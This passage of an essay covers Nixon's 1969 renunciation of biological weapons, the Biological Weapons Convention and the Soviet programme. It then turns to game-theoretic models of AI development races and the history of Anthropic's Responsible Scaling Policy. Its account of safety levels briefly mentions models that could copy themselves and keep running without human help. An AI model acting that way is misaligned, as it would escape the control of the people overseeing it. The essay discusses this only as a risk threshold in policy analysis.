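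Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, started the formal process by asking for an immediate review of the weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of summaries of the official papers. He later reminded a subordinate that the study had been his idea. His department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, discussed the weapons on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later.

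The order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all use of biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. It limited American work on them to defence, called for a plan to dispose of the stockpile, and endorsed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare. Nixon went further than Meselson, who had argued in his September paper for joining the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons but lets countries keep stockpiles and use them in reprisal.

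### How much was Meselson's doing

The armed forces had little interest in biological weapons. By Meselson's account, Fort Detrick struggled to find a service that wanted to buy one. A commander has to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on the dose needed to infect a person, and for most diseases nobody knew that dose. Tularemia was an exception, because hundreds of conscientious objectors had volunteered to be infected with it and treated with penicillin. Meselson also says even Laird's office told Nixon the country had little need for such weapons.

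The White House had its own reasons to renounce biological weapons, since doing so would help it answer its critics without giving up much. In March 1968, nerve gas from an army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. Meselson had also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, adds that the administration felt an urgent need to answer public criticism, which the Vietnam War had fuelled.

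But Nixon could have found reasons to keep the weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes him as ending the programme just as it reached fruition after 25 years. The journalist David Hoffman (2010), in *nixon decision of 1969*, an exchange of emails with Meselson, described several thousand pages of reports on field tests from the 1960s. The reports suggest that the army had spread live germs over as much as 7,000 square kilometres, about half the area of Connecticut. Nixon nevertheless told the public that the weapons were unpredictable. The reports may overstate the programme's success, since their author worked in it. Hoffman also found a memo correcting 12 of the 30 tables the army used to predict casualties, some of which were wrong by a factor of ten. Michael Guhin, the aide who assembled the papers for Nixon's decision, told Hoffman he thought the decision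 rested on larger considerations than the tests.

In the same September paper, Meselson argued at length that using tear gas in war would encourage other countries to arm themselves and lead to deadlier gases. American forces had by then used about 7,000 tons of one kind in Vietnam, mostly to support ordinary combat. Nixon exempted tear gas, along with herbicides, from his renunciation. Advising the same White House in the same year, Meselson prevailed on biological weapons, which the forces hardly wanted, but not on tear gas, which they were using.

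Meselson's influence is clearest in a smaller decision, about toxins, three months later. Toxins are poisons made by living things, though skilled chemists can make some of them too, and Nixon's announcement had left their status unclear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep all toxins, however they were made. Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and Kissinger recommended the same. The State Department and Meselson wanted to give up all toxins, and Nixon did so in February 1970.

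Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one section of his paper on toxins had mattered to the president. It concerned Nixon's credibility and repeated a newspaper editorial's question about how he could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. If that is right, the prospect of looking foolish influenced Nixon more than any strategic argument did. The story rests on Meselson's recollection, and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the 1969 decision in his memoirs. Still, Nixon overruled both the military and his own adviser, so it is plausible that the paper was the deciding factor.

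The larger decision probably depended less on Meselson. The defence secretary wanted a review, the public was restless and the generals didn't much care, so the germ programme might well have shrunk without him. His main contribution was a reason to end it completely. In an interview with John Rezek of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that the memorandum prepared for Nixon rested on two points: the United States had more reliable weapons for every major military need, and keeping a germ programme would undercut its efforts to stop others from starting one. He had been making both points since 1963.

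When Meselson was asked what he would advise people working on other weapons today, he said "Go to the top". He added that he was not sure he could have succeeded without knowing Kissinger. Szilard and the petitioners of 1945 had no such friend, and they were asking the government to hold back a weapon it badly wanted to use.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they have. The Convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

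Inspectors would have had a hard job anyway, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and much of the difference lies in what people intend to do with the product. Nixon's order allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it, which a suspicious foreigner could easily mistake for a weapons programme. Inspectors who verified an AI agreement by tracking chips would at least have a specialised product to follow.

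The argument that had won in Washington also made cheating seem less important. If biological weapons add little to a nuclear power's strength, a nuclear rival gains little by secretly keeping some, and there is less reason to delay a treaty until that rival accepts inspectors.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union pursued biological weapons even though, by the same logic, its thousands of nuclear missiles should have made them unnecessary. Around 1973, after signing the Convention, its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug business. At its height in the 1980s, the whole Soviet programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in about ten months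 of war. As a defector, he had reasons to exaggerate, but the plant was real, and the United States later paid to dismantle it.

Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The renunciation was genuine, but Soviet officials couldn't verify that, just as Americans couldn't see inside Biopreparat.

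On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people east of the Urals, accidentally released a cloud of anthrax spores. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, which later helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores.

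American intelligence suspected the plant within a year. The CIA consulted Meselson, who was more doubtful. He thought the official estimates of how much anthrax had escaped were much too high, and when he asked the army's test centre at Dugway to check them, its figures agreed with his. The quantity mattered because the Convention allows small amounts for research on vaccines, so an escape of a gram would be far less incriminating than one of many kilograms.

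In 1988 Meselson helped bring Soviet health officials to the United States to present the story about the meat, which he judged plausible. He had some reason to distrust American accusations. In the early 1980s the United States had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as yellow rain, for attacks in South-East Asia, and Meselson and his colleagues had concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Meselson Archive's *CBW Writings* includes his 1987 article on the subject, "Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses". But he was wrong about Sverdlovsk, and his reputation made a false story more credible.

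President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it. He also ordered an end to the offensive programme. Meselson took a team to the city that year. Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* recounts that he used weather records to work out the date of the release, while his wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, interviewed the victims' families. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the plant on 2 April, when the wind blew from the north. Sheep and cows had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, and they made the story about the meat very hard to believe.

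Meselson deserves credit for proving his earlier judgement wrong, but he did so only in 1992, when Russia let him in. He was one of the most capable people in the field, yet in the 1980s he studied the medical evidence, questioned Soviet officials in person and still could not tell whether they were lying. A politician choosing an adviser on biological weapons in 1988 could hardly have found one with a better record.

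The persuasion of 1969 worked on the American government, but it could not bind the Soviet Union, whose conduct outsiders could not see. Persuading Soviet leaders too would not have helped, because they had already agreed to the ban on paper. The Americans had no way to check compliance, and they learned the scale of the Soviet programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature.

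### What the treaty still did

The United States destroyed its entire stockpile of biological weapons within about three years of Nixon's decision. Whatever the Soviet Union did, this removed the risk that the stockpile would be stolen or leak. The Sverdlovsk leak showed that such weapons can kill people who live near them. By Meselson's argument, the country gave up very little safety, since it kept its nuclear weapons, and it never had to fight anyone who used biological weapons against it.

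The treaty's effect on other countries is harder to measure. Meselson told Rezek that any state that used biological weapons, or even admitted to having them, would risk drastic international action. Nearly every country has now joined, and none openly claims to have such weapons. Some have cheated or tried to, and Iraq secretly built anthrax weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. But even the Soviet Union hid its programme, so it could not threaten anyone with the weapons, and other governments had no open arms race to join.

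A Soviet negotiator on chemical weapons once explained to Meselson how a treaty can help without verification. A committee usually decides whether to start a weapons programme, and when the generals propose one, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what happens if the other side finds out. Suppose a programme is worth *G* to a government, exposure would cost it *C*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. The programme then looks attractive if

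*G > p × C*.

With a 5% chance of exposure, the cost must be more than 20 times the gain to deter the committee. If inspections raise the chance to 50%, the cost only has to be more than twice the gain. A norm raises *C*, which may be enough to deter a government that is only mildly interested. The Soviet government was more interested than that, and it had good reason to think it could keep a secret.

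Governments did try to add inspections. In September 1994 the members of the Convention agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it, and they spent years on a verification protocol. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard to avoid the conclusion that governments have since wasted two decades. The treaty on chemical weapons does have inspections, and the chemical industry helped design them. Monsanto and DuPont each lent the negotiators an expert.

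Meselson, who served on the American delegation at one of the meetings on the biological protocol, blames the drug industry's trade association. He says it assumed that factory visits would hurt its members and never asked them. After the United States had left the talks, he put the question to Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, over lunch. Vagelos said that his company would welcome verification, since its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories and not in its factories. Other executives may have felt differently.

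## How much a cautious minority can do in a race

A nuclear power that gave up germ weapons lost little even if a rival kept them. AI developers expect to lose a great deal if a rival gets ahead, so how much they lose by being cautious depends on what everyone else does. Two simple models quantify this. In one, developers race for a prize and choose how careful to be. In the other, they all mean well, but any one of them can make a mistake that affects everybody.

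### What a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

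A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is how much it minds a rival's safe success. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader has an advantage of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team has two options.

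- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind.
- It can overtake by cutting precautions. It has to make up the gap, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ, and winning is worth about *s* − Δ.

The team behind holds off as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the most the leader can keep is

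*s = min(1, Δ/e)*.

Suppose the lead is 0.2, a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. The leader can be completely safe if enmity falls to 0.2, or if enmity stays at 0.4 and the lead doubles.

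Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is equally hostile to its rivals, but in their model only the second-placed team's hostility limits how cautious the leader can be and still win. The leader would have no more room for caution if it were glad to see its rival succeed. A cautious team may therefore do more good in second place than in first. If it doesn't mind who wins, it has no reason to skip precautions to overtake, and the leader can take its time. OpenAI promised something like this in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start helping it.

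A cautious leader might also do better by giving up the lead, a possibility the paper does not discuss. Suppose the leader in a two-team race is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 1, and the leader announces that it will maintain complete safety. The rival can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, so the risk is about 20%, instead of the 80% it would be if the leader tried to stay in front.

This works only if the rival believes the announcement and also fears a disaster. It may also fail if a third team is close behind the second, because those two will then race each other. A developer who thinks its rivals don't see the danger at all has a better reason to stay in the race, though each rival may think the same about that developer.

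### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
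| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

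Newer models mostly agree that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical number the firms race even though each can expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In the model, mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project that joins the race.

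A more surprising result of the 2013 model is that ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting a corner would decide the race. That result is not fully general, since *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* identifies two opposing effects of revealing rivals' capabilities, one of which is that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them. A group that wants mutual restraint also badly needs to know whether anyone is breaking an agreement, which is different from knowing who is ahead.

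### One careless developer

Joliot-Curie's decision to publish in 1939 is an example of the problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several people all want what is best for everyone, and each can take some action and judges independently whether it is a good idea. If it is a bad idea, the most optimistic of them may still go ahead. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so earlier and had not, but his decision alone was enough to give the country its most hated pest.

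If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 40%, even if none of them is selfish or especially foolish. Real developers' errors are probably not independent, since they read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5%, so the real figure is probably between 5% and 40%.

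The formula also shows how little a careful group can reduce the risk by becoming more careful. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the tenth has a 30% chance.

| Change | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 36% |
| The nine halve their risk | 33% |
| The nine eliminate their risk | 30% |
| The tenth halves its risk | 22% |
| The tenth becomes as careful as the others | 10% |

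The careful developers make up nine-tenths of the industry here, but even if they were perfectly safe, the danger would fall by only a sixth. They would do far more good by finding a precaution the tenth developer is willing to adopt, or by getting a government to require one.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that well-meaning actors can avoid the curse by talking to one another, deferring to an existing authority, or voting. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 is one of their examples. In theory, voting is very effective. If the ten actors, each with a 5% chance of error, vote and respect the result, the chance that six or more of them err is about three in a million, again assuming independent errors. But people who decided early that a technology was a bad idea may never have learned to build it, so a vote among those who can build it, such as frontier AI developers, would leave them out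 and be biased as a result.

An actor who cannot consult the others can still allow for the possibility that its own judgment is the outlier. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the typical error in judging an action's value is 1 unit. An actor with one equally able peer should go ahead only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54 units, and an actor with three such peers only if its estimate exceeds 1 unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise stresses that the curse does not affect everyone, because people who take their own fallibility into account act more cautiously, but the tenth developer is probably not one of them.

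A cautious minority has more power when everyone must agree before anything happens. If ten parties must consent and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block the plan. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one mistaken party can also block something good, as a single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. They also acknowledge that lone dissenters have often turned out to be right. A veto would help a small group that wants to prevent something, but no AI developer has one over the others.

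### Slowing down alone

A developer may be able to reduce the danger a little by holding back, because its own system is among those that could cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much by modelling three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate AI engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

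When the three race, each spends half its computing power on this research, they finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would spend only 0.06% on it, take 69 months, and face a risk of about 6%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the results as illustrations, not forecasts.

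If one laboratory adopts the 0.06% by itself, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of it comes from the restrained laboratory's own system. If the rivals had not responded, the risk under Gan's formula would be 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

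Eighteen points is a poor return for giving up nearly all of a company's research, and a company that cared only about profit wouldn't do it. One that really feared the catastrophe might think it well worth doing, but its investors would have to keep agreeing while two rivals pulled ahead. Anthropic's safety commitments have faced that kind of pressure.

### Methods that rivals copy

In these calculations, each unit of safety slows a team by a fixed amount. A small group of researchers can reduce that amount by inventing precautions that slow teams less and sharing them freely. Suppose a new method halves the slowdown in the two-team race. The team behind must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can keep *s* = 2Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the risk falls from 80% to 60% at full enmity, and from 50% to zero at an enmity of 0.4.

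Halving the progress a developer must give up for safety therefore helps as much as doubling the leader's lead, and it doesn't require anyone to hold back or trust anyone else. This is probably a competent minority's best opportunity in the model, provided rivals can't also learn from the safety method how to build stronger AI systems.

Some of the benefit may be lost, because developers who feel safer go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, going faster cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The rest still compares well with what one laboratory achieves by slowing down alone.

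Gan also considers what would happen if laboratories copied everything from one another. If each published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### Customers and the law

Drug companies have good reasons to release products quickly, yet they do not usually compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this is because markets, courts and regulators penalize carelessness in established industries. They think these pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it might hurt are not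 customers, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" defines cooperation as every developer keeping up an acceptable level of care, which they can do while still competing. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another, gain a lot if all are careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by being careless alone, and lose a lot if everyone is careless.

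Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each developer therefore gets 1 more by being careless, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

A fine of more than 1 for carelessness solves the problem, because each developer then does better by being careful whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other.

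Customers are less reliable. Suppose they leave a careless developer when a careful one is available, cutting the careless developer's payoff from 4 to 2. If both developers are careless, customers have no better option and each developer's payoff stays at 1. Let *p* be the chance that the other developer is careful. A developer can then expect 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from being careless, so being careful is better only if *p* is above 50%. Safety-conscious customers can therefore keep an industry careful if it already is, but they may not be able to make a careless industry change.

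Askell and colleagues point out that a single round is the pessimistic case. Developers who meet repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness in later rounds. Repetition helps less if progress becomes so fast that one developer might get permanently ahead, because the others would have no later chance to respond.

Industries can also set up their own inspectors. American nuclear operators did this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which people generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. A likely reason is that the competent few who ran the nuclear scheme had the support of a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose penalties.

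In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal safety controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, all of them would also put more into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

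### Fear of disaster

A disaster would ruin the companies too, so fear of one may slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh work out when it would, using a model in which safety research advances at a steady pace and danger arises only when the most capable system gets ahead of it. The two firms in the model can either race or keep pace with safety research.

Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and safety advances half as fast. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 4% a year. If both slow down to keep pace with safety, they grow by 2%. Racing therefore adds 2 percentage points a year, so the firms will race if the yearly risk of disaster from running ahead of safety is below 2%.

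Above a 2% risk, both firms do better by slowing down together, and they can sustain it. But they can also remain in a race until the risk reaches 5%, because a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 10%. Between 2% and 5%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A few respected people could make a large difference in that range by convincing each firm that the other is willing to slow down. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, unless the danger is so great that a firm does better by slowing down even when its rival can cheat undetected for a long time.

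The firms in this model know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about it, and two firms that both estimate the risk at 1% a year will race even if it is really 10%. Better evidence of danger could therefore change their behaviour without any appeal to conscience.

Other models are less encouraging. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone does not by itself slow anyone down. James Miller's racehorse bettor, who could not prevent the end of the world, likewise ignored it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader creates the danger and can reduce it by slowing down.

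Governments may have more reason than companies to expect their own restraint to help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how uncertain the technology is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race too.

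Being first may also be worth less to companies than the 2013 model assumes. Askell and colleagues note that firms that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If being first is worth little, a company can be cautious without losing much.

### Fear of falling behind

People may respond more to their position in a race than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play an AI race and analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending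 on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponent's last move did. Other things being equal, the odds of playing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

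These later findings deserve some caution, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The players were also not running companies, and each player's risk affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster might hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models played the same game with more extreme strategies than people did, so companies should not assume that an AI adviser will be as moderate as a typical person.

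If fear of falling behind drives people to take risks, a mistaken belief about who is ahead can make disaster more likely. In the two-team race with an enmity of 0.4, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can keep its safety at 0.5. If it wrongly thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it will cut its safety to 0.25, and the risk of disaster will rise from 50% to 75% even though nothing about its rival has changed. The Americans who raced to build the atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out made a larger mistake of this kind.

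A few well-informed people could correct such a mistake if the developers trusted them. But some developers may not want it corrected. A company asking for money or lighter regulation has a good reason to say its rivals are close behind.

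## Anthropic under commercial and government pressure

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought powerful AI could be very dangerous, but they set out to build it because they hoped a careful company among the leaders would make the others more careful. Anthropic has since become one of the leaders. It promised to pause if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities, then withdrew the promise. In 2026 the Pentagon shut it out for refusing to lift two limits on how the armed forces may use its AI.

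### Joining the race to make it safer

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that this would go well. In a later statement, quoted by a forum commenter called kouteiheika, the company calls its decision to build such AI a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

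One reason is that safety researchers need the strongest models to study. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *The Checklist* that staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority for now, subject to safety rules that might be very demanding. Anthropic also hoped to set an example that rivals would have commercial reasons to follow, which it calls a "race to the top". It hoped, too, to use what it learned about its own models to persuade governments to act.

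The bet goes wrong if Anthropic makes powerful AI arrive sooner or makes its rivals hurry. A reader commenting on a discussion-forum copy of the founding essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, accepts that the money has to come from somewhere but objects that the result looks like an accelerated race. The commenter argues that anyone who gives a really pessimistic scenario even a one-in-three chance should make slowing the race a top priority. Other critics say that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier, then pushed it with Claude 3 Opus and later models. Amodei has said that other companies started the commercial race.

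Whether a safer developer reduces the total risk depends on how it affects its rivals. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 27%. Adding a fourth developer with a 2% chance raises the total to 29%. If the newcomer's example lowers each rival's risk to 9%, the total is 26%, slightly below the original 27%. If competition from the newcomer instead raises each rival's risk to 12%, the total is 33%, and it would still be 32% if the newcomer were perfectly safe. Nobody can observe how the 2020s would have gone without Anthropic, so we can't directly check which effect it had.

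### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Scaling here means making models more capable, for example by training them with more computing power. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the containment levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put the models it had then at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

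Each level required precautions. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could release the model, leading experts had to try hard to get dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet these requirements in time.

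Anthropic also planned to detect danger early. It would test a model each time the model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, and it aimed to design the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering a warning on one test would then be at most two-thirds of the way to that level by the next.

The 2023 policy left Anthropic little room to use competitors' conduct as an excuse. It allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. But a footnote stated that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment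 to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy.

The policy did affect how the company worked. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model was below level 3, so it switched on the level 3 precautions. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who began working on the policy full-time that year, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many busy teams had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. He isn't sure this particular goal was worth the effort.

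Anthropic had already begun to loosen the promise. In 2023 it had committed to defining level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025. In the same month it switched on the level 3 precautions, it changed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level didn't call for protection against such theft. The second edition, of October 2024, had also reversed the footnote about competitors. The new footnote, as worded in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to lower its own precautions if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. To do so, it would have to admit the danger openly and press the American government to regulate.

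### What the 2026 rewrite changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, and has made smaller changes since. The promise about pausing went through three stages.

| Version | When Anthropic will pause or delay | How rivals' conduct matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its precautions fall behind its models | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency |
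| 2.2 (May 2025) | Until the required security is in place | Anthropic may lower its precautions if a rival is careless |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | If it is clearly ahead, or needs to catch up with rivals who are all careful | It decides whether the promise applies |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its level 3 precautions whatever anyone else does. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its most capable models will not cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

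Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. One promise applies if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Neither applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when race pressure is strongest.

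A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise. If Anthropic had four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, there would be only a 41% chance that the promise applied. Anthropic may still pause whenever it likes, and the policy says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases. About six weeks after the rewrite, it held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although the new policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. But outsiders now have weaker grounds for holding the company to such restraint.

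### The reasons and the critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite.

- Its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
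- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that keeping weights safe from the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, thinks it would be bad for careful companies to slow down alone while others continue. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the weights against states by then without something like a pause, which could last years. He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone to take the risks more seriously while the evidence is ambiguous, and expects that most people would see it as crying wolf.

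The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company to stop. The same people built the model, tested it and stood to lose from a bad result. The biologists at Asilomar had a similar conflict of interest, but they were deciding about months of delay, and hardly any of them had investors.

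Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped design such policies in 2023. He admits that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression. He says the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Anthropic's public explanation put more weight on outside pressure. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

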